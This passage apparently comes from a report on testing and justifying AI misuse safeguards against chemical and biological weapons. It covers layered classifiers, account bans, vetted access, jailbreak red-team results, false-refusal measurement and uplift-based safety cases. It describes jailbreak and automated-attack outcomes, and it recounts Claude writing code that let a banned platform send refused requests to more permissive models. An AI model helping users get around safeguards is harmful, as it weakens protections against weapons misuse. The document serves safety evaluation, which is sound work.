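| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, request classifier and answer classifier | 0.5% |

The first figure is low probably because the red-teamers reworded their questions so heavily that many no longer drew out harmful answers. The request classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the answer classifier stopped three in four of the rest. The layers clearly did not all miss the same attacks. But the prompts came from people attacking an earlier system, and a new attacker would keep searching for requests that every layer misses.

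Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same software. During the red-teaming, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged a response. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, warned that OpenAI's safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure.

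Each layer of safeguards also adds false refusals. Two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests will together block up to 0.2%. The second filter can add false refusals even if it catches no harmful requests that the first one missed.

### Accounts, bans and vetted access

A blocked request is weak evidence that the user is dangerous. Suppose 10 in every million requests are dangerous and a classifier blocks 0.05% of all traffic, or 500 of that million. Even if it catches all 10, the other 490 blocked requests are harmless. A developer that banned everyone it blocked would mostly ban students, doctors and chemists.

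Human reviewers look at whole conversations and the history of the account. At OpenAI, specialists in biological threats review suspicious accounts, and the company tries to stop banned users from returning under new names. To test the process, OpenAI fed two days of red-team traffic into its review system. Staff found and banned every active red-teamer, though someone who sends a few careful questions a week would be harder to spot.

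Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer keeps no copy of their conversations. These agreements protect trade secrets and patient records, but they also leave the developer with no conversations to review for misuse. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

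Researchers who need fewer restrictions can apply for vetted access. Anthropic assesses organisations for exemptions under ASL-3 by checking whether they are legitimate, whether they follow company policy and how well they protect their systems. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers approved professionals several Claude models with looser limits on biology. OpenAI assesses applicants to its own programme on their biosafety, security and intended use. Approved users get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the system still blocks help with weaponisation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* says that the most sensitive biological capabilities remain reserved for trusted users.

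Vetting means judging the person asking instead of each question. It makes approved accounts a target, since anyone who steals their credentials gets past the classifiers. Anthropic monitors how customers exempt from the classifiers use its models and pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials. An assessor should treat vetted access as a separate form of release, with its own estimate of residual risk.

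### The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons. Anthropic says no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

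| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus, planned for a military institute | The classifier blocked the requests, and investigators then traced them to a platform serving dozens of researchers |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave limited help over several weeks |
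| Grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it |
| Atlas of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding medicines | The work went largely unimpeded |
| Computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The work went largely unimpeded |

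Anthropic could not tell whether this work was legitimate. All five projects had plausible civilian uses, such as vaccines, painkillers or early warning of a pandemic. The company was suspicious because of who was involved and how they behaved. Users hid their locations, shared accounts through resellers and, in the toxin redesign case, asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. But a scientist in a country Anthropic does not serve might hide their location just to get access, and might keep a report vague to protect unpublished work.

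Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, was less cautious and classed the research among "efforts by bad actors". In both toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users for evading its regional restrictions. A rule about location is easier to enforce than a judgement about intent, but it also stops harmless scientists. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

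The bans did not always last. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention agreements. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this switching, because the operator had presented it as a way to avoid needless refusals. One developer's safeguards can therefore lead a determined user to switch to another developer's model and continue the work.

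The toxin cases showed a problem that better classifiers would not solve. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, but the users in these cases were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot allow beneficial work and prevent harm when the two look the same, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. But at least four of the five cases involved people evading regional restrictions, who could not simply have applied for approval. Vetting would keep the strongest models from such users, but it would not determine whether their research was dangerous.

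## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Once a developer has chosen its safeguards, it has to show that they would stop the people in its threat scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a procedure for this in 2025. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns its policy into a claim that testers can check, and names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. It might say that the safeguards must prevent a novice with $30,000 and three months from getting sustained help with a chemical weapon.
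2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists the measures that stop users from getting harmful answers, the measures that keep attackers off the system altogether, and the measures that keep both working over time.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. The developer collects results from red teams, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders run some of the tests or review the developer's own.
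4. Establish a plan for regular assessment. The developer decides when it will test again, because new jailbreaks can undo a good result.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes down why the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. UK AISI wants outsiders to criticise this justification and the developer to publish it, with redactions if necessary.

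The requirement set in the first step determines what counts as evidence in the third. For example, if the requirement concerns novices who need months of help, testers should look for jailbreaks that work on many questions.

### Building the set of test requests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that FAR.AI used to compare models from four companies. It contains 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that give no motive, and half make the harmful intent obvious. A safeguard that mainly reacted to suspicious wording would do well on the requests with obvious intent but could miss the technical ones.

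A language model drafted the requests. Two subject experts then reviewed each technical request, judging whether it made scientific sense, whether the answer would have much legitimate use, and whether someone could make the request sound innocent without changing its substance. The team rewrote requests that failed this review.

The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other areas, because many of the materials and procedures involved are also used in industry and teaching. Some of the chemical requests may therefore deserve a partial answer. To account for this, a developer can publish how often its reviewers disagreed and report the disputed requests separately.

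A test set's coverage matters as much as the refusal rate. Suppose 490 of a developer's 500 chemical requests are about making an agent and 10 are about obtaining materials. An assistant that refused all of the first group and answered all of the second would score 98%, even though an attacker could get help with a whole step of the threat scenario. The developer should report a rate for each step and judge the safeguards by the lowest. There is reason to expect such gaps, because UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, even within one category of misuse, some systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

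A service can also block biological requests well and chemical requests poorly. When Timm and colleagues sent their requests without any attack, each of the four services blocked more than 80% of the biological requests before the model began to answer. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked less than 3% of the chemical requests at that stage and left the rest to later safeguards, such as the model's own refusals. Those later safeguards may be good enough, but the biological results provide little evidence about them because most of the biological requests never reached them.

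### Grading answers by their usefulness

Recording whether the model refused is the simplest way to grade an answer, but it is unreliable because a model may apologise and then give the dangerous details anyway, or agree to help and offer nothing an attacker could use. Timm and colleagues told their human graders to ignore how an answer opened and judge its substance.

The team's automated grader gives each answer three scores between 0 and 1: how fully it complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is, and how many of the expected harmful details it includes. An answer counts as a failure of the safeguards only if it scores at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. The team compiled the list of expected details, called a rubric, from another model's answers to the same request.

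A rubric of this kind measures how detailed an answer is, not whether it is accurate. Testers using it can count a confident answer full of errors as a safeguard failure, and may overlook a correct answer that takes an unusual approach. If they need to know how much the answers that get past the safeguards would help someone, they should have a specialist read a sample.

Automated graders also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared their grader with human judgements of 600 answers and rechecked every disagreement. The grader missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. For chemistry, it missed 19.0% and wrongly flagged 7.6%, although the 7.6% comes from only 66 answers.

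When failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers to chemical requests are harmful. At those error rates, the grader would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 75 harmless answers. The measured failure rate would be 8.3%, when the true rate is 1%. People therefore need to check every flagged answer, along with a sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful ones the grader missed.

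### Direct requests and automated attacks

Direct requests are the easiest test to run and show how the system responds to someone who doesn't try to get past its safeguards. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times, to imitate a person who keeps asking the same question. None of the four models gave a harmful answer to any of the 72 chemical requests. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests across all areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

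The team then tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on the same models. It called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had refused every direct chemical request, had universal jailbreaks for chemistry. The team estimated that an attacker with its tools would spend about $102 to find one for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model.

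A direct-request score therefore provides almost no evidence about attacks, and a biological result under attack provides little evidence about chemistry. Even the two clean results are limited, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which are more powerful and more expensive. The grader also misses some successful jailbreaks, so one that truly worked on 90% of chemical requests would register at about 74%, just below the team's cutoff.

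Developers also run fixed sets of attacks, because they can repeat them on each new version. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made 10,000 test inputs by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set that covers biological, violent and cyber requests but lists no chemical ones.

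OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that read each answer and change their approach over several turns. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a stated number of attempts. This standard is much harder to meet than an average. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would withstand ten in a row 90% of the time, but a hundred only 37% of the time.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks that people report. According to Penligent, a security company, UK AISI, an outside tester, still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before the launch.

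### Red teams, bounties and government testers

Skilled people try things that no fixed test includes. The results below come from Anthropic, UK AISI and The Decoder, a news site.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 invited red-teamers | Early Anthropic classifiers | More than 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
| The public, February 2025 | Anthropic classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons | At least 33 hours for each person who finished, and 50 on average | 339 people got past the first question, and four answered all eight |
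| UK AISI experts | A leading model, biological requests | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a weakness that was already public |
| UK AISI experts | A leading model released six months later, biological requests | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, which the testers had to develop themselves |
| UK AISI experts, 2026 | GPT-5.5, cyber requests | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |

Anthropic's public challenge is the most informative of these tests for chemistry. Even people with a successful method had to work to get from one question to the next. After seven answers, the eighth took at least three more hours. But participants got feedback from Anthropic's grader on how good each answer was, which a real attacker wouldn't have. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Without it, an attacker would have trouble telling a correct answer from a plausible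 mistake.

The successful answers also contained fewer of the expected details than an unsafeguarded model's answers, averaging about 69% as many across the eight questions. Much of this gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the figure is weak evidence of what a more patient attacker could have extracted.

Anthropic tested the value of one jailbreak more directly in a trial that asked 24 novices to plan how to acquire a virus. One group used only the internet, another used an unsafeguarded model, and a third used the safeguarded model with an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, and the group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks damage a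 model's answers this much. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found that the most capable models lose little ability when jailbroken, and advised developers not to rely on such a loss in their safety cases.

Public bounties let testing continue after a release. Anthropic's top reward of $26,000 works out to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. If a jailbreak is worth more than $26,000 on the black market, its finder has a reason to sell it instead of reporting it. A bounty programme that receives few reports is also hard to interpret, since perhaps nobody competent was looking. The developer should publish the number of active participants and the hours they spent, as well as the number of valid reports.

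Government testers can combine expert skill with access that the public does not have. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its biological safeguards and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguard layers so that the testers could attack others separately. This access makes testers more likely to find a weakness in the time available, so the time they take does not directly predict how long an outsider would need.

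By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A pass mark of "no universal jailbreak" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies who must look and for how long. Neither model in the institute's biological comparison would have passed if the mark had been no universal jailbreak found in 500 hours of expert work.

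The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours is still a real improvement, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But it applies to one of the best-defended kinds of request. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his red team at UK AISI needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. UK AISI has not published a separate time for chemical weapons, so a developer cannot assume that its chemical safeguards are as strong as its biological ones.

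Davies calls the time a red team takes to break a safeguard "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's experience and on which attacks the team already knows, and it falls sharply once someone publishes a working method. Clymer and colleagues use such measurements to estimate risk, but they first have to adjust for differences between the red team and real attackers.

Safeguards that have long resisted attacks can also fail suddenly. Human red-teamers spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and fully succeeded only once. UK AISI then developed an automated attack that defeated the classifiers.

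### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers send 300 independent harmful requests and the system handles every one safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. The limit rises if the grader misses harmful answers. If it misses 23.6% of them, 300 apparently clean trials rule out only rates above about 1.3%.

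Even a low failure rate gives a persistent user a good chance. A system that refuses 99.4% of requests, as Muse Spark did on Meta's chemical test set, fails 0.6% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

After 500 tries, it is 95%.

These calculations treat each try as independent, which is unrealistic. Some requests may get through every time and others never. If 6 requests in every 1,000 always get through and the rest never do, the safeguards' average failure rate is still 0.6%, but someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 0.6% chance of getting an answer. The 45% figure may therefore be far too high for a user who just repeats a question.

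An estimate based on the 0.6% failure rate may be far too low for an attacker who learns. Each refusal can reveal something about the safeguards, so later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, most requests get through, both for them and for anyone they give the method to. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which an unnamed system declined a request about a lethal mixture but gave a recipe after UK AISI's red team had sent thousands of automated questions and prompts. Since release gates are mainly about determined attackers, tests in which attackers adapt should count for more than the average refusal rate.

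A test also provides less evidence when its trials are not independent. Timm and colleagues sent 72 chemical requests ten times each, and the safeguards held in all 720 trials per model. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 0.4%. But the tenth copy of a request adds much less information than a new request. If each request is counted once, the test shows only that no more than about 4% of similar requests would succeed within ten tries.

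Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of trials, m is the number made with each request, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same request. Anthropic's 10,000 attacks used 25 questions, or about 400 attacks per question. If ρ were 0.1, an invented figure, they would be worth about 245 independent trials, and the margin of error on the result would be roughly six times as wide. New questions would improve such a test more than further variations on the old ones.

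All these margins also depend on the test requests being a random sample of what attackers would ask. If the testers left out a step of the threat scenario, a larger sample won't correct for the omission.

### Counting false refusals

A system that refuses every request passes every safety test. Evaluators should therefore report a false-refusal rate with every safety result, and measure both on the same version of the system with the same classifier settings. The table shows three hypothetical systems.

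| System | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmful requests handled safely under attack | Ordinary conversations refused | Harmless chemistry questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 99.4% | 92% | 0.05% | 4% |
| C | 99.6% | 94% | 0.06% | 35% |

System A is useless. System C looks slightly safer than System B and almost as convenient for the average user, but it refuses about a third of harmless chemistry questions. Few conversations are about chemistry, so these refusals hardly affect the refusal rate for ordinary traffic. Developers should report the refusal rates for both harmless chemistry questions and ordinary traffic.

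The harmless chemistry questions should be close to the boundary with harmful ones. Working chemists, doctors, farmers and teachers can write questions from their own jobs. Reviewers can pair each with a harmful request on the same subject to check whether the system distinguishes between them or just reacts to the topic. An answer too vague to act on should count as a partial refusal. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6.

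The two false-refusal rates need different sample sizes. If a system wrongly refuses 0.05% of ordinary conversations, a sample of 5,000 would contain two or three refusals on average and have an 8% chance of containing none. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 50, enough to estimate the rate as between roughly 0.04% and 0.06%. Refusals are more common for the chemistry questions, so a sample of 300 may be enough. At that size, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

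Even an excellent safety result is hard to judge without a false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Timm and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5's service rejected all 360 harmful requests before the model began to answer, but they published no false-refusal rate. They tested Fable 5 in July 2026, when Anthropic's first biology classifier for it was still blocking almost every biology question. The biology result therefore shows that the safeguards were strict, but not that they could tell dangerous biology questions from ordinary ones.

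### Signs of a weak test

If a developer has tuned its safeguards to the test set, high scores show only that it has fixed the attacks it knew about. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in Astra's fixed set from an automated attacker that it had not used in training. A much lower score on that half would have suggested that the model had learned defences against particular attacks instead of a general one. Comparisons with older models can also mislead. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse.

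Testers may also have too little time. Anthropic's red-teaming totaled more than 3,000 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 405 people it invited. Everyone who finished the later public challenge needed at least 33 hours. The systems and rules differed, so the comparison is rough, but many short attempts are a poor substitute for a few long ones. A developer should report the longest time any one tester spent, as well as the total.

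The tested system may also differ from the released one. In its public challenge, Anthropic used larger classifiers than in its products and tolerated more false refusals. It acknowledged that the released system might therefore be easier to defeat. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found the cyber jailbreak, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version held up.

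Testing the model alone can understate or overstate how well the whole product is protected. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the results probably understate the whole system's protection. But a product may also have search tools, file uploads or a memory of past conversations, and each gives attackers another way to attack. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red teams should prioritize the whole product and realistic threats. Testing single layers helps identify which one failed, but the release decision should depend on tests of the complete system, with the settings and forms of access that users will have.

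## Turning test results into a risk estimate and a safety case

A red team usually reports how long its members took to get past the safeguards. A risk threshold is about harm, so the developer still has to work out how much harm a delay of that length would prevent. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published an "uplift model" that turns the red team's times into an estimate of how many attempts at harm would succeed. Their safety case then sets out the argument for release as a series of claims, with evidence for each.

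A developer can skip the uplift calculation when an attacker would spend longer getting an answer out of the assistant than finding it elsewhere, because the assistant is then clearly little help. The uplift model is for less obvious cases, where safeguards slow attackers but do not stop them.

### The uplift model

The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- R is the risk, in whatever unit of harm the developer chooses, such as deaths per year.
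- a is the expected number of attempts per year. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.
- D is the expected harm from each successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker spends on an attempt.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds.
- f(t) describes how many attackers are willing to spend each length of time. The integral uses it to average p(t) over all attackers.

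The success curve p(t) has three versions: p₀ with no model, p₁ with the unsafeguarded model and p₂ with the safeguarded one. They give the three levels of risk R₀, R₁ and R₂, and the uplift from releasing the safeguarded model is

U = R₂ − R₀

Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f(t) and p₀(t), and use the capability tests to estimate p₁(t). The red team's results then determine p₂(t):

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

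Here r is the number of the attacker's dangerous requests that the model has answered, Q is the number the attacker would make per month without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time the attacker spends getting past the safeguards for those r answers. Getting r answers would take r/Q months without safeguards, and safeguards add E(r) to the time the attacker needs to reach the same chance of success.

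Suppose that without safeguards, an attacker would make 60 requests a month and so get 30 answers in half a month. If safeguards add half a day per answer, the same 30 answers take a whole month.

The developer also has to allow for bans, which would constantly interrupt a red team. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the red team's accounts open and recording each time the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results for each recorded ban. If a new account takes two days and the system would have banned someone five times, E(r) rises by ten days.

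### A worked example

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success causes 1,000 units of harm, and the developer accepts an uplift of at most 50 units. All these figures are invented. The table shows the chance of success for attackers willing to spend one, three or six months.

| Time spent | Share of attackers | No model | Unsafeguarded model | Safeguards double the time needed | Safeguards multiply it by six |
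|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.3% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 20% | 1% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Average chance | | 0.34% | 3.7% | 1.48% | 0.37% |
| Risk (units per year) | | 34 | 370 | 148 | 37 |
| Uplift | | | 336 | 114 | 3 |

For the unsafeguarded model, the average chance is 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.7%. Multiplying by 10 attempts and 1,000 units gives a risk of 370, and subtracting the 34 that would exist anyway leaves an uplift of 336.

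The last two columns come from the same success curve at shorter times. With the unsafeguarded model, the chance of success is 0.1% after a sixth of a month, 0.4% after half a month and 1.6% after one and a half months. If safeguards double the time needed, an attacker with one month has the same chance of success as one with half a month and the unsafeguarded model, which is 0.4%.

Only the safeguards that multiply the time by six pass. The weaker ones cut the uplift by two thirds but still leave more than twice the accepted amount. Attackers who spend six months are a fifth of the total but account for 60 of the remaining 114 units. A developer that underestimates how long the most determined attackers will keep going could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

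An attacker's chance of success cannot fall below p₀, the chance without the model, because the attacker can always ignore the model. The formula for p₂ does not include this limit, so it could give a value below p₀ for very strong safeguards. In that case, the assessor should use p₀ instead.

The paper's formula for R₀ contains p₁, apparently by mistake, since the definitions call for p₀. In this example, the formula as printed would give a baseline risk of 370 and an uplift of −222 for the weaker safeguards, which would imply that releasing the model reduces risk.

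The example also assumes that every answer takes the attacker extra time. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, further answers take almost no extra time. Suppose finding one takes three months. Attackers with one or three months gain nothing, but those with six have three months of full access and a 4% chance of success. The uplift is then 60, which is over the threshold. Three months of full-time work is roughly 70 times the seven hours that UK AISI's experts needed for the better-defended model in their biological comparison.

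Quick repairs can force an attacker who has a universal jailbreak to put in substantial effort again. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours, so a jailbreak might yield only a few useful answers before the attacker needs another. Real developers are slower, and Anthropic reported in February 2026 that fixing the jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

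### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The developer must first express that level as a number, T, which was 50 in the worked example. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk by more than T. The claims below support it.

| Claim | Evidence in the example | What could undermine it |
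|---|---|---|
| The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known path | Experts' reading of the capability tests | A second path to harm, or attackers with more skill |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | A missing step in the threat scenario |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones, apart from a justified difference in how often the developer repairs them | A comparison of the two versions | A later change to the product |
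| Red-teamers are more competent than the novices, and at least as well equipped and motivated | Records of their skills, access and pay | Testers who own shares in the company and gain from a release |
| The model behaves in testing as it will in use | Arguments that hidden misbehaviour is implausible | A model that recognises tests |
| The estimate of time lost to bans is cautious | The second red team, with an allowance for illegal methods it could not try | A cheap market in verified accounts |
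| The uplift model does not understate the risk | Expert judgement of its inputs and assumptions | A wrong guess about attackers |
| Risk would stay below T for at least a month even if the safeguards suddenly failed | The simulation described below | A faster path to harm |
| The developer will correct the deployment within a month of identifying a rising risk | Written policies | A jailbreak that takes longer to fix |
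| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them | The developer switching them off |

The claims depend on one another. A perfect red-team result is worth little if the test requests leave out a step, and a good uplift model doesn't help if users can reach a version without safeguards. Stating the claims separately lets a reviewer identify which one they doubt.

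The third claim needs careful justification. In the hypothetical test, the developer repairs the safeguards after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. In the product, it repairs them only every 24 hours. This makes the tested version look stronger, but without the three-request rule, a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in a day. Experts in the example judge that a real novice could not use more than three answers a day. If a novice could use more, the test overstates the protection.

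Expert judgement also supports the first two claims, the allowance for illegal methods, and nearly every input to the uplift model and the simulation. The safety case makes those judgements visible but does not improve their accuracy.

### A sudden universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In each run, attackers start on random dates, and on a chosen day someone releases a universal jailbreak. From then on, every attacker continues from where they are, as fast as the unsafeguarded model allows.

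The worked example shows why the risk rises gradually. An attacker who has spent three months against the stronger safeguards has a 0.4% chance of success. If a universal jailbreak appears that day, one more month raises the chance to 1.6%, and two and a half more months raise it to 4%.

In the simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also recommend rehearsing the response before release.

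The three months depend on the example's inputs, and the one month is an arbitrary placeholder for however long a developer expects to need to respond. The response starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk, which leaves two of the three months to notice the jailbreak. That may not be enough if whoever finds it keeps it private.

Another assumption is that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack. Publicity could draw in new attackers, and the risk would then rise faster than in the simulation.

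Anthropic's experience suggests that detection is the harder part to verify. Between May 2025 and its *Risk Report* of February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak. Its contractors found none in private forums either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to get into the right forums. It had also put less emphasis on searching past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results were rarely useful enough to act on. It therefore relied more on its bounty programme, which averaged more than 100 active participants a month and by then paid up to $45,000. The participants work on eight biological questions, so the programme provides little evidence about chemistry.

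### Guessed inputs

Nobody has measured how many people attempt such attacks, how long they persist or how often they would succeed. These inputs are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the decision. In the worked example, the weaker safeguards fail with an uplift of 114. With 4 attempts a year instead of 10, the uplift would be about 46, and the same safeguards would pass.

Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists doubted that anyone can rigorously measure how much AI adds to biological capability. FAS (2026) attributes the difficulty to uncertain biological data, conditions that vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge (practical skill that people rarely write down). These problems make it hard even to set a credible baseline.

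Tacit knowledge has a large effect on the success curves. If written instructions are not enough for laboratory work, p₁ may be only slightly higher than p₀. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case supports a higher estimate of what determined amateurs can do, but he had no AI assistant, so it is also a reason to raise p₀, and the estimated uplift could rise or fall.

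Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to its details. They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and that developers can allow for the uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs.

Cautious estimates can overstate the risk because their safety margins multiply. If a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the harm per success and the added chance of success, an uplift of 10 becomes 80. Against a threshold of 50, the release would fail because of the safety margins alone. Clymer and colleagues warn that assessments like this risk "crying wolf". A more informative approach is to publish a range for each input and state which changes would reverse the decision.

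### Harms that need only a few answers

The uplift model works best when an attacker needs steady help for months. Suppose instead that ten answers give the attacker everything useful. At 60 requests a month, each answer takes half a day, and the stronger safeguards multiply that by six, adding two and a half days per answer. The attacker loses 25 days and then works at full speed. Someone with six months would still have more than five left, enough for a chance of success above 4%. The overall uplift would be at least 99, compared with 3 when attackers need help throughout.

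Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify for harms that can be reached by many routes or that happen too quickly for the developer to respond. For harms with many routes, they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, because if attackers cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get help with the rest. They leave the problem of fast harms to later work.

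Anthropic's assumption that an attacker would need help for weeks or months is open to the same objection, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. The assumption also concerns biological processes, so a developer cannot simply apply it to chemistry. Anthropic considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe of similar size because an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. In the uplift model, this would mean less harm per success, but it would not show that chemical attackers need more answers or more time.

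### Attackers who share methods

A red-team member's time shows what it costs one person to get past the safeguards. Real attackers can copy a method from someone else and avoid most of that cost. If a share s of attackers had a free universal jailbreak and the rest faced the stronger safeguards in the worked example, the uplift would be

U = 336s + 3(1 − s)

This passes 50 when s is about 14%, so one attacker in seven would be enough to make the strongest safeguards fail, even if the average red-teamer still took as long as before.

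Clymer and colleagues respond by letting the red team use other people's jailbreaks as well. Its members can search the internet, follow social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, with at least the resources a novice would have. Testing continues after release, so that a newly published method quickly lowers the estimate of E(r). The developer also buys jailbreaks when a novice could afford them. These measures should catch methods that circulate openly, but offer less protection against a small group that keeps a method to itself.

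The release may also increase the number of attempts, because people who would never have tried alone might try with a capable assistant. With the stronger safeguards, the uplift in the example would exceed 50 if attempts rose from 10 to 23 a year, even though each attempt would still have only a 0.37% chance of success on average.

### Other quantitative models

Later work handles some of these problems better. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

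1. How many people there are with a given level of training.
2. What share of them could make a suitable virus in a laboratory.
3. What share of those the authorities or other obstacles would stop.
4. What share would try in a given year.
5. How often an attack would grow into an epidemic.
6. How many people an epidemic would kill.

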